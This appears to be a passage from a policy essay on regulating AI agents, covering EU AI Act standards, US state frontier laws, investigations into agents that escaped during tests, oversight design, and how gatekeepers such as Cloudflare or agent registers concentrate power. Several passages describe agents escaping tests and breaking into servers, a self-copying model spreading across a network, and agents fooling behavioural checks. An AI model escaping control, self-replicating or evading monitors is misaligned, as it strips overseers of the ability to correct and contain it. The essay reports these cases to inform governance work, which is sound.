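Three more drafts, on accuracy and robustness, data quality, and bias, were at the working stage. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts straight after a favourable vote in the public consultation.

The finished standards may still leave developers a lot of discretion. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the accuracy standard offers metrics and methods but doesn't set how accurate a system must be before it can be sold. The Future Society, a think tank, predicted that the standards would "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts after release in ways its developer cannot trace.

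### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law gives the missing standards as a main reason for the delay, along with the slow creation of national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the extra time does not materially reduce the work companies have to do.

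This case counts against the view that private standards are quicker than legislation. Legislators proposed and passed the amendments in under eight months, while the standards were still unfinished after three years. The standards bodies had a harder task than the engineers behind MCP, though, who could release something that worked and fix it later. A European committee has to turn words like "appropriate" into requirements that will carry legal weight in 27 countries.

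The high-risk rules also exempt systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. This gives developers a reason to release agents before December 2027. But developers replace the models inside their agents every few months, and a new model would presumably count as a significant change.

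### A code for the models underneath

Separate rules, which took effect earlier, cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which most agents run on. The strictest apply to the most capable models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how. More than a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society helped write it, though critics complained that large American developers had privileged access near the end. Meta refused to sign the code, but *Regulating AI Agents* counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

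The code deals with agents more directly than the Act does. Developers must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. They must test a model the way an agent would use it, with tools and over long sequences of actions, and bring in outside evaluators. The code also lists ways to make agents safer to deal with, such as methods of identifying them and tools for monitoring incidents, but lets each company decide whether these are suitable and necessary.

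The July amendments state that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so signing has less legal value than some descriptions suggest. *Regulating AI Agents*, for example, treats compliance with the code as creating a presumption, as with harmonised standards. A developer can still rely on a code to show that it complies, once the Commission has assessed the code as adequate. The lack of a presumption could matter in a dispute, because the AI Office would not have to start by assuming that a signatory had done enough.

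Developers that break the rules for general-purpose models risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Does the law apply during a test?

The first serious use of these rules may concern the break-ins of summer 2026. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office, on the advice of a panel of scientific experts, asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their security, outside evaluations and how they monitor use of their models. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026).

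Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the answers.

The companies have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the Act doesn't apply. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face.

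There are arguments for both readings. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an attack on a real company's servers took place in the real world, whatever the tester intended. But a real-world test normally means a planned trial of a product, and an accident does not fit that description well. The Commission's better argument may be the one Bloomberg's sources describe, that the companies did not properly assess the risks of their own research. The answer could also differ by model, since a developer testing a model already on sale can hardly claim that the testing is pre-market.

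A broad exemption for testing would cover the period when an escaped agent can do the most damage, because developers test their models' hacking abilities with safeguards weakened. But if only the companies that disclose accidents face investigation and fines, others will learn to hide theirs. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, while Google kept quiet until a newspaper had the story. The remedy is to punish concealment more heavily than the accident, which requires a clear duty to report accidents in testing.

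### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that focus on large developers of frontier models, whatever customers intend to use the models for. This avoids the problem, which arises under European law, of deciding what a general agent is for.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
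| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Duties and deadlines | Publish a safety framework; protect whistleblowers; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Broadly similar to the other two |
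| Outside audit | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |

New York has already opened its register, according to The Paypers. It lists developers, not individual agents. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois audit the first of its kind in a state law.

The penalties are light by European standards. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and California up to $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The laws will work mainly through publicity and through lawsuits, which a published framework makes easier because opponents can quote it against a company that departs from it.

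Much of this law codifies what companies were already doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024, before any law required them. California and New York made such frameworks compulsory and left companies to write most of the content. The incident-reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections depart more from existing practice, since companies seldom volunteer to report bad news quickly or protect the employees who disclose it. The Illinois audit resembles the one in the Accord, but a company can't withdraw from it.

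The state laws also show the limits of waiting for voluntary practice. Legislators had a model to copy because developers were already publishing frameworks. But almost no developers signed their agents' requests or shared logs with the sites their agents visit, and none of the three laws requires either.

California's law describes something like a rogue agent. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The known break-ins of 2026 fell far below that threshold, so most of them would probably not have required a report.

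### Outdated rules, small developers and incumbents

The AI Act lends support to critics' common warning that a law will be out of date by the time it applies. The Act sorts systems by purpose, which is hard even for experts. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The Act also has little control over the companies that make the tools agents use. They must agree in writing to help the developer of a high-risk system, but suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, and that exemption would cover many MCP servers.

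Supporters of the Act can answer that its broad definition of an AI system did cover agents, although hardly anyone had them in mind when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The details are in standards and guidelines, which are easier to change than the Act. The 2026 amendments also show that legislators can move quickly, but those amendments mostly postponed and simplified requirements, because companies and governments were asking for that. Adding duties for agents would meet more resistance.

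The cost to small developers is easier to deal with. The amended Act lets smaller companies file simpler technical documents, scales their quality checks to their size and limits their fines. The American laws apply their main duties only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. But a small company can still build a dangerous agent. This risk is tolerable while nearly all capable agents run on models from a few large developers, which have duties of their own. It grows as models that anyone can download improve, because a start-up could then build on one without any large company being responsible for it.

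Exempting small companies also weakens the claim that large ones use regulation to shut out competitors. That claim is stronger in Europe, because people from industry dominate the committee that writes the standards. A shorter form also does little for a newcomer if the standard itself suits its larger rivals. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards process fails, but it would need people with the expertise to do so.

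The AI Office may not have the staff it needs to enforce the AI Act. In late 2025 it had 125 staff spread over six units, some of which promote AI rather than police it. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 200 people to implement the Act. METR employs about 30 people just to evaluate the risks of agents, and offers technical staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn at most about $109,000. If the office cannot hire such people, it has to rely on companies to explain their own systems, and it could come to see things as they do even if everyone acts in good faith. Citizens cannot easily make up for a weak regulator, because they can complain to the authorities but have no right to sue under the Act.

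### Human oversight at machine speed

The objection most specific to agents is that people are too slow to oversee them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. The recruitment agent can rank a thousand applicants while its supervisor reads one CV. If the law requires her to approve every decision, either the agent loses most of its value or she approves everything without checking, like the traveller who always clicks "allow". *Regulating AI Agents* points out that an emergency stop is no substitute, because somebody has to specify its triggers in advance, and agents are useful precisely in situations nobody planned for.

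The best reply is an oversight layer of the kind commenters asked NIST for, in which a person sets the limits beforehand and separate software enforces them. Nannini and colleagues want developers to control an agent's access to tools and data this way. A recruitment firm could let its agent rank applicants and draft emails, but allow only a separate program to send rejections, once a day, after a supervisor has checked a sample. She could do that properly in an hour. The Act's wording is loose enough to allow this arrangement, and the unfinished standard on oversight could state this explicitly.

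*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes that the law limit how much agency an AI system may have. It divides agency into three properties: how rigidly a system holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking anyone, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. Regulators could require tests before release, set stricter limits for sensitive uses such as power grids, and forbid systems above a fixed ceiling.

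The measurements would come from inside the model. As a language model works, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*, that represents what it is processing. Boddy and Joseph would train a probe, a simple statistical test, to find the direction *v* in those numbers that corresponds to, say, persistence. To make the agent more or less persistent, software would shift the numbers along that direction as the model runs:

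```
h  →  h + αv
```

A second probe would measure the result, and the software would adjust α until the measurement matched a target between −1 and 1. Because the probes measure the model's internal state, it would be harder for an agent to fool them with good outward behavior.

The proposal would give regulators a number to enforce, which the European rules on oversight lack. But Boddy and Joseph have yet to test it, and they concede that it needs validation across different agents and uses. People who run a model on their own computers could also easily remove the limit. And persistence is a large part of what users pay for, so a legal ceiling would have to allow an agent to suggest flying to Faro when the direct flight to Lisbon is full, while stopping one that looks for a way to break into a locked server.

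## How oversight infrastructure concentrates power

Whoever enforces a limit on what agents may do must be able to see and stop their actions. An organisation that can do this across many services can also do it for reasons unrelated to the limit. Governments have already used the international payment system in this way.

Banks usually send international payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. It links more than 11,000 banks, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy. Banks set it up for convenience, but after the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed its records to search for terrorists' payments. The public learned of this only in 2006. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks because European Union law forbade it to serve them. It suspended some Iranian banks again in 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions, even though European governments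 objected.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) uses SWIFT, a messaging service for banks, to explain how a network gives a state power. Some participants in a network, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest. A state can learn what passes through the hubs (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from them (the "chokepoint effect"). Hubs form without anyone planning them, because newcomers tend to connect to whoever is already well connected, and a messaging service becomes more useful with each bank that joins. A rival with a better service would still have to persuade many users to switch at the same time.

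A hub gives a state this power only if the state has legal authority over the hub and the laws and agencies to use that authority. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies have both in finance, so together they can monitor and block payments. In internet communications, the United States can demand information from American companies but has no legal means of making them cut off another country.

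The international relations scholars Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected networks to spread power among several hubs, and the imbalances between those hubs to shrink. Farrell and Newman have good evidence against this for trade and banking, where studies find that the United States and Britain are exceptionally well connected. They concede that the internet has become hard to map, and that their theory doesn't apply to markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure.

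Power over agents could end up dispersed or concentrated. Many airlines sell plane tickets, so if United rejects a traveller's agent, the traveller can try another airline. But checking signatures, listing trusted agents and approving card payments are network services, and American companies such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Mastercard already provide them. These services can give power to companies as well as states by letting them see what people do, refuse agents and approve deployers, and by making others depend on them.

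### Seeing what people do

A person who doesn't use an AI agent leaves her flight searches with an airline, her symptoms with a clinic and her overdraft with a bank. If one agent deals with all three for her, its deployer may hold all of this in a single log, along with her instructions and the options she turned down. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that information about agents could amount to information about their users. They also thought agents might be easier to watch than people, because everything an agent does passes through its deployer.

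Agent logs could enable surveillance without anyone building a surveillance system. People give agents more tasks to save time. Deployers keep logs to improve the product or because a law requires it, and a few large deployers end up with the logs of millions of people. Anyone with access to those logs, such as a government with a subpoena, an employee or a thief, can search across all of those people at once. The US Treasury, for example, got records of international payments from SWIFT instead of building its own system to collect them.

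A legal duty to keep logs strengthens this effect, because a deployer can't hand over records it never stored. The AI Act's six-month minimum covers only high-risk systems, such as the CV-ranking agent. Extending it to every agent would also create an archive of what people ask their agents to do.

### What only pooled records show

Central records also have advantages that critics of concentration tend to overlook. They can reveal harms that no one would see by watching a single agent or website. Twenty pricing agents that raise fares together each look normal alone, which is why Chan and colleagues wanted monitors to compare them. They also noted that an agent moving its user's savings to another bank is doing its job, but if a huge number of agents moved savings out of the same bank within an hour, that bank could fail.

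Repeat offenders pose a similar problem. Suppose a thief has 200 stolen card numbers and an agent that tries one at each of 200 airlines. Each airline sees one declined payment, which is common with honest customers. Only someone who can see that the same agent, or the same person, made all 200 attempts would recognise the fraud. A card network could probably spot it, because it already pools payment data. Nobody has comparable data on agents that try 200 passwords or send 200 fake refund requests.

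To pool records, investigators need identifiers that mean the same thing everywhere. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across several organisations, treats two controls as the foundation for the rest. One is a log of the whole chain of execution, including what each agent did and what it passed to the next, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. The other is a persistent identifier for each individual agent, rather than for each type of agent, because two identical copies may have done different things. A signature that covers thousands of users, as most signatures on agents' requests now do, would not meet this requirement.

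Governments want such identifiers for their own agents as well. Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August that agencies could secure agents only if they started with "a common identity system", according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). He planned to start testing tools for it in the autumn. The system would cover agents inside government, where it is much less worrying because one employer is responsible for all of them.

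The case for pooling data on agents at large is strong, but it covers only limited data. Catching the card thief requires knowing which agent contacted which airline, when, and whether the payment failed, but not the agent's instructions, its reasoning or the pages it read. The US regulator that pools traders' data similarly limits it to large traders. The case for central monitoring therefore justifies a hub that holds a few facts about each of many agents, but an operator that asks for full logs needs another argument.

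### Shutting agents out

A single website has little power over an agent it blocks, but this changes when many sites let one company decide which agents to block. Each site owner turns on a filter that follows the company's list, so the company can change what all of those sites do by editing one entry, without anyone ordering them to act together.

Cloudflare is the clearest private example. *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* (Hogg and Hwang, 2025) reports that about 20% of all websites use the company. These include more than 80% of the sites that use a reverse proxy, a service that receives visitors' requests on a site's behalf. The paper also gives Cloudflare over 82% of the market for protection against bots and floods of traffic. At one point it describes this as 82% of "the web", which can't be right if only a fifth of websites are customers. Most of the others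 have no such protection. Still, one company's settings can affect a fifth of all websites, far more than any airline or shop could close to agents on its own.

After Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default unless they pay, Hogg and Hwang of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objected that the company updates its list of AI bots unilaterally, with no public oversight of what counts as an offender. Cloudflare also has interests of its own, because it planned to handle the payments between crawlers and sites. Hogg and Hwang ask whether a new crawler that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners might "conveniently end up on the block list", but they give no example of this happening.

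Cloudflare responds that it is "one option, not the whole stack". In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, on the company's blog, Cloudflare employees Galilee, Papper and Galloni write that the specifications it builds on, including MCP and Web Bot Auth, are open standards that anyone can use. They say that site owners decide which agents to admit and choose their own identity and payment providers, and that Cloudflare's own products get no privileged access. They add that a site that blocks a customer's agent blocks the customer, so owners have a reason to be careful about blocking.

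A competitor can check the same signatures, as Akamai does, and a site owner who dislikes Cloudflare's choices can override them or leave. But most owners will never look at the setting, which is what gives Cloudflare's default its power. Cloudflare's list also isn't part of the open standard. Any company may verify that a request came from agent.example, but Cloudflare decides whether agent.example belongs in the category that its customers let through.

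Cloudflare's claim to be neutral is weak. Galilee and colleagues write that publishers, merchants and agent builders can trust the company because it doesn't compete with them, but the same post introduces Kitesurf, a browser for agents that runs on Cloudflare's servers. Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which sell remote browsers for agents and were among the first companies Cloudflare recognised as signed agents, now depend on a competitor for that recognition. Cloudflare may well treat them fairly, and it would lose customers' trust if they caught it doing otherwise, but outsiders have no way to check.

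Hogg and Hwang would rather extend robots.txt, so that any site could state in a common format which uses of its pages it permits. One company would then no longer control the list, but crawlers could ignore a site's requests, as many already do. Hogg and Hwang accept that technical blocks and perhaps laws would have to back up the new format, but someone would still have to run the blocks.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

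Governments can also shut out an AI company by putting it on a list that many others must follow. Anthropic had insisted on contractual limits on how the government could use its Claude models, because it was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. In March the government declared it a supply chain risk under two laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

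Besides ending the department's own purchases, the designation let the government prohibit contractors and subcontractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. A company that had built a logistics agent on Claude would then have to rebuild it or give up the contract. The designation did not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite rulings. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government. Her decision is still in effect.

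On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The majority did not dispute the Californian decision and had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the government may not blacklist a contractor merely for openly enforcing limits on its own product, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

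Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stays in force until a court or the department changes it.

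The government can reasonably argue that an army shouldn't have to buy a tool that might refuse an order. That argument supports not buying Claude. It is less clear why the argument should apply to a contractor's software, though a contractor's tools can also fail in a military operation.

The effect on other companies may matter more than the effect on Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* concludes that the ruling could let the government use a law traditionally aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States already had authority over the AI companies on its territory, and a purchasing law now gives it some of the legal means to shut one out. Anthropic's restrictions were a form of oversight because they were an attempt to control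 what its models could do. Other developers now know that they can lose government work by keeping similar controls.

### Approving deployers

A certifier puts the same kind of pressure on users rather than companies. Chan and colleagues feared that useful services would accept only certified deployers. Users would then have no good alternative to those deployers, which would have less reason to serve them well.

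In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) explains that Cloudflare lists a signed agent only if its deployer applies, follows Cloudflare's policy and sends enough traffic. Cloudflare removes agents whose traffic drops off and restores them when it returns. Nemethi describes this as both quality control for paying customers and "gatekeeping in the broader web context". He writes for a site that promotes its own way of verifying agents, so he isn't neutral, but his point about traffic is a good one. A minimum makes sense for Cloudflare, which can't judge the behaviour of a bot it rarely sees. But it works against the agents that need recognition most, such as one for speakers of a small language or a new one with 50 users.

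Governments have begun to influence who gets access to the models that AI agents run on. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity that told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers submit models for evaluation before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and works with the government to select those partners. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days.

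The aim is sensible, because a model that finds security flaws can help a hospital or a power company fix its systems before criminals get a similar one. Some organisations have to get access first. Anthropic was already choosing them for its Mythos model, and on the day of the order it raised their number from roughly 50 to 200. A government may know better than a company which power stations matter most.

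But the order gives no criteria for choosing partners, as lawyers writing on Mondaq point out. A company that the government leaves out can therefore hardly show that the decision was unfair. The lawyers advise companies that run critical infrastructure to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection, which suggests that good relations with officials may count for more than need. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) warns that the government may ask trusted partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. An official who could pick partners for any reason could also expect favours in return.

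Participation is formally voluntary. The order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Mondaq's *New AI executive order addresses frontier models and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, and it promises to protect developers' confidential information. The article still argues that participation may become close to compulsory, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Developers deciding in June could also see what had happened to Anthropic in March, though the two measures have separate legal bases and nobody has shown that the government linked them.

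The order concerns models and affects agents indirectly. Most agents run on models from a handful of developers, so a company that gets a new model a month before its competitors can start building with it or using it for defense sooner.

### Depending on the operator

The main protection against a private gatekeeper is that people can usually leave a service they dislike. This protection weakens as they come to depend on the service. Farrell and Newman compare this to Facebook, which has held off rivals that offered more privacy, because nobody gains much by moving until their friends move too.

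Any competent company can check signatures, but Cloudflare's customers depend on it to handle unsigned traffic, which is most traffic. Hogg and Hwang note that Cloudflare uses machine learning to recognise bots that disguise themselves, and such a system improves with more traffic to learn from. A site that moved to a small competitor would probably let in more fraud. Large email companies beat the volunteer blocklists in the same way. Nemethi adds that Cloudflare supplies the checks, the rules and the statistics together, so the best experience is inside its network.

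The Defense Department's case against Anthropic was also about dependence. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. The evidence for this was thin in places. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version after deployment, and the court relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. The worry is still legitimate, and it applies outside the military. An airline that runs its help desk on an agent, or a traveller who lets one handle all her bookings, also relies on a developer that can change the agent's behaviour overnight. The developer can stop a useful agent with the same controls it uses to stop a dangerous one.

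### A register for every agent

Several proposals would make one system of recognition compulsory. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which draws mainly on Australian law, proposes that anyone who uses an agent for "consequential activity" must register it. Each entry would tie the agent to an identified person or company and to machine-readable instruments that define its authority, for example by setting a spending limit. Software would check those instruments before each significant act, then allow the act, block it or refer it to a person. The responsible person could also revoke the agent's authority.

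The paper compares a register of AI agents to existing registers. Companies must be registered before they can trade, and cars and ships before they can lawfully travel. Registration doesn't prevent accidents, but it means somebody can be held responsible for them. After the attack on Hugging Face, nobody could tell from the traffic whose agent was responsible, a problem that such a register would address.

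Blycha and colleagues' strongest example is an agent that copies itself. They cite a test by Anthropic in which, in four of five trials, an openly available model spread to all eight computers in a network, though the researchers had made the break-in step trivial. Such an agent has no owner to sue and no single place to switch it off. But it needs computing power, money or data, and anyone it dealt with to get them would ask for a credential it doesn't have. Blycha and colleagues accept that this would not stop the agent from hacking a device and using it directly.

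The protection grows as more sellers refuse unregistered agents, because those agents can then find fewer resources. The paper therefore recommends requiring registration before large numbers of unregistered agents are in use. It also cites an estimate that the necessary infrastructure could bring Australia $42.36 billion in benefits within a decade, but acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the economic effect.

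The proposal includes safeguards against surveillance. The register would hold only identities and a bare legal record, with names left out, and the detailed history of an agent's actions would stay with the parties involved. The operator would be independent of every company that builds or deploys agents, and would owe duties to a court or regulator. A government could run the register or accredit another operator. These safeguards address surveillance well but do little about exclusion, because the operator could still leave an agent off the register.

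Because the system's two protocols are open, a country could replace the register's software with any version that conforms to them. But it would still depend, less visibly, on the protocols' steward for the specification, tests and certification, and therefore for the decision on what conforms. The steward is currently Nooriam, the company that developed the protocols. One proposal is that an independent standards body could take over, or could hold the protocols while Nooriam maintains them, as SWIFT has maintained an international standard for financial messages since 2004. SWIFT is an awkward precedent, given what governments have done with it.

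### What a refusal costs

When no law requires a standard, it works because some parties refuse to deal with agents that don't meet it. In the model of compliance used earlier, a deployer identifies its agents if it loses enough by not doing so. The larger that loss, the more power the refusing party has over the deployer.

To see this, let V again be the value to a deployer of access to all services. Let g be the share of services whose admissions one gatekeeper controls, and r the fraction of the lost business that the deployer can make up elsewhere. If the gatekeeper refuses its agents, the deployer loses

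```
R = g(1 − r)V
```

The deployer will accept any demand that costs it less than R. Suppose V is 100 and the gatekeeper asks only for an identifier, which costs 1. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Gatekeeper | g | r | Cost of refusal (R) | What the gatekeeper could demand on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One airline | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Nothing, since the deployer won't even pay for the identifier |
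| A network in front of a fifth of services | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | Up to 9 |
| A compulsory register that every service must consult | 1 | 0 | 100 | Up to 99 |

The airline has too little power to enforce the standard or to abuse its position. The network can make the standard work, but it could also charge a fee, insist on seeing the deployer's logs, or set conditions that favour its own products, and the deployer would comply until the total burden reached 10. The register could impose almost anything, because its refusal cost is 100, when slightly more than 1 would be enough to get identifiers adopted.

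A legal mandate increases the gatekeeper's power in two ways. It raises g, because services that would have accepted the agent are no longer allowed to. It also lowers r, because the deployer can't switch to a more tolerant service. United's ban leaves a traveller with other airlines, and a block across a fifth of the web leaves the other four-fifths open. If a law required every airline to refuse unregistered agents, an agent that the registrar turned down couldn't use any of them.

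The model overstates a register's power in one respect. Some agents would get around the register by posing as people on ordinary websites, so r would not be zero for everyone. But the deployers most willing to do this are the ones a register is meant to catch, so it would have the most power over honest companies that obey it.

Some compulsory registers work differently. The European Union requires developers to record high-risk AI systems in a public database, but a shop or bank doesn't have to consult the database before it deals with one. A developer that fails to register faces a fine, capped by law, and its customers can still use the product while it disputes the case with the authority. Blycha and colleagues consider it a weakness that the database has no link to an agent's conduct. They are right, but the missing link also means that nobody can use the database to switch an agent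 off. They also describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for tiered registration that brings legal protections. An unregistered agent would lack those protections but could still do business.

A mandate can also bring checks that a private gatekeeper doesn't offer. Cloudflare owes a rejected deployer no hearing, whereas a public registrar would normally have to give reasons and answer to a court. This helps only if the court acts in time. The Defense Department designated Anthropic in March, and in late November the case was still open and the restrictions were still in force. Anthropic could survive the wait because it had many customers outside defence. DigiNotar lost the trust of every major browser at once and was bankrupt within the month, and a small deployer struck off a national register would be in much the same position.

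## Ways to oversee agents without a single controller

A compulsory register has so much power because an agent it rejects has nowhere else to go. In the formula R = g(1 − r)V, a gatekeeper has less power if it controls access to fewer services (lower g) or if rejected agents have good alternatives (higher r). Other designs leave R unchanged but limit what the gatekeeper learns or require it to justify its refusals. All of these designs give up some oversight, and few exist yet in a form that agents use.

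### Identifiers that users attach themselves

A traveller who runs her own agent doesn't need a certified deployer if she can identify the agent herself. Chan and colleagues hoped in 2024 that free software would make this easy, as Let's Encrypt did for websites. Web Bot Auth already comes fairly close to that, since she needs a web address, a pair of keys and a small file that lists the public key. Cloudflare has also published sample code that lets a small site check signatures against several registries without paying a large network to do it.

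If a user identifies her agent by a web address she registers herself, no deployer holds a log of her errands or can force her to accept its terms. The address is good enough for an airline that wants to contact her about a faulty booking. But it is nearly useless for finding a thief, who can drop it and register another within minutes.

The airline may want to know more than a web address. *AI Identity* describes verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a person or agent keeps in a digital wallet. A bank could sign a statement that the traveller holds an account, and her agent could show it to the airline without the agent or the airline contacting a central identity provider. The Decentralized Identity Foundation received a version for MCP, called MCP-I, in March 2026. A separate draft, TRAIL, defines different identifiers for organisations, agents and identities that people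 sign themselves. None of these schemes can detect whether someone has manipulated the agent's reasoning.

### Five certifiers instead of one

An airline that wants someone else to vouch for agents can recognise several certifiers. The registry format that Cloudflare proposed allows this, and Akamai already sorts agents with valid signatures into its own directory. The working group standardising Web Bot Auth must avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address the effects on the openness of the web, according to its charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth*. The charter also rules out assigning reputations to particular bots, so the standard will leave registries and certifiers to decide whom to trust.

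Suppose the airline recognises five certifiers. Four are competent, but each makes the wrong decision about one agent in ten, independently of the others. The fifth either always refuses a particular honest agent, perhaps because that agent competes with one of its partners, or approves anyone who pays. The results depend on how many approvals the airline requires.

| Approvals required | Chance that the airline turns away the honest agent that the fifth certifier refuses | Chance that the airline admits a dangerous agent that the fifth certifier approves |
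|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.01% | 100% |
| At least three of five | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| All five | 100% | 0.01% |

Under the middle rule, the honest agent needs approval from at least three of the four competent certifiers. Its chance of failing is

```
1 − (0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1) = 0.052
```

If approval from any one certifier is enough, an agent that is refused can apply to another, so no certifier can demand much. But the laxest certifier then sets the standard, and agents with something to hide will seek it out. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites and often didn't check the policies it claimed to have verified. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. The DigiNotar intruder exploited the same weakness, because browsers accepted a certificate for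 Google from any certifier on their lists.

If all five must approve, each has a veto and can demand as much from a deployer as a single registrar could.

The three-of-five rule looks like a good compromise only because the example assumes that the certifiers make mistakes independently. If all five consult the same blocklist, or one government pressures all of them, they behave like a single certifier. Three audits also cost more than one, which is hardest on small deployers. An airline might sensibly accept any one approval for an agent that looks up fares and require three before an agent can change the bank account that receives refunds.

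Competition between certifiers also inconveniences deployers. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, an early draft for the IETF, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) want a bot to need only a few credentials to reach most sites. They consider sites repeatedly requiring new ones the worst outcome. The easiest way to avoid that is to have few certifiers, so convenience favours concentration even when nobody is trying to dominate the market.

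### Asking for identifiers only where the risk is high

A gatekeeper that controls access to only a few services has less leverage. Chan and colleagues suggested requiring identifiers mainly from agents that use high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. They also thought that overseeing businesses' agents might matter more than overseeing personal ones, and that a law could apply only to businesses above a certain size.

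Suppose that such services account for 3% of the value of access in the formula, and that an agent cannot replace them. With V at 100, a deployer refused access to them loses R = 0.03 × 100 = 3. That is enough to make the deployer pay 1 for an identifier, but the registrar can extract only 2 more, compared with 99 when every service has to consult the register. The registrar could still extract most of the value of an agent built to order laboratory supplies, since nearly all of that value lies in those services. This seems acceptable in exchange for keeping track of who orders pathogens.

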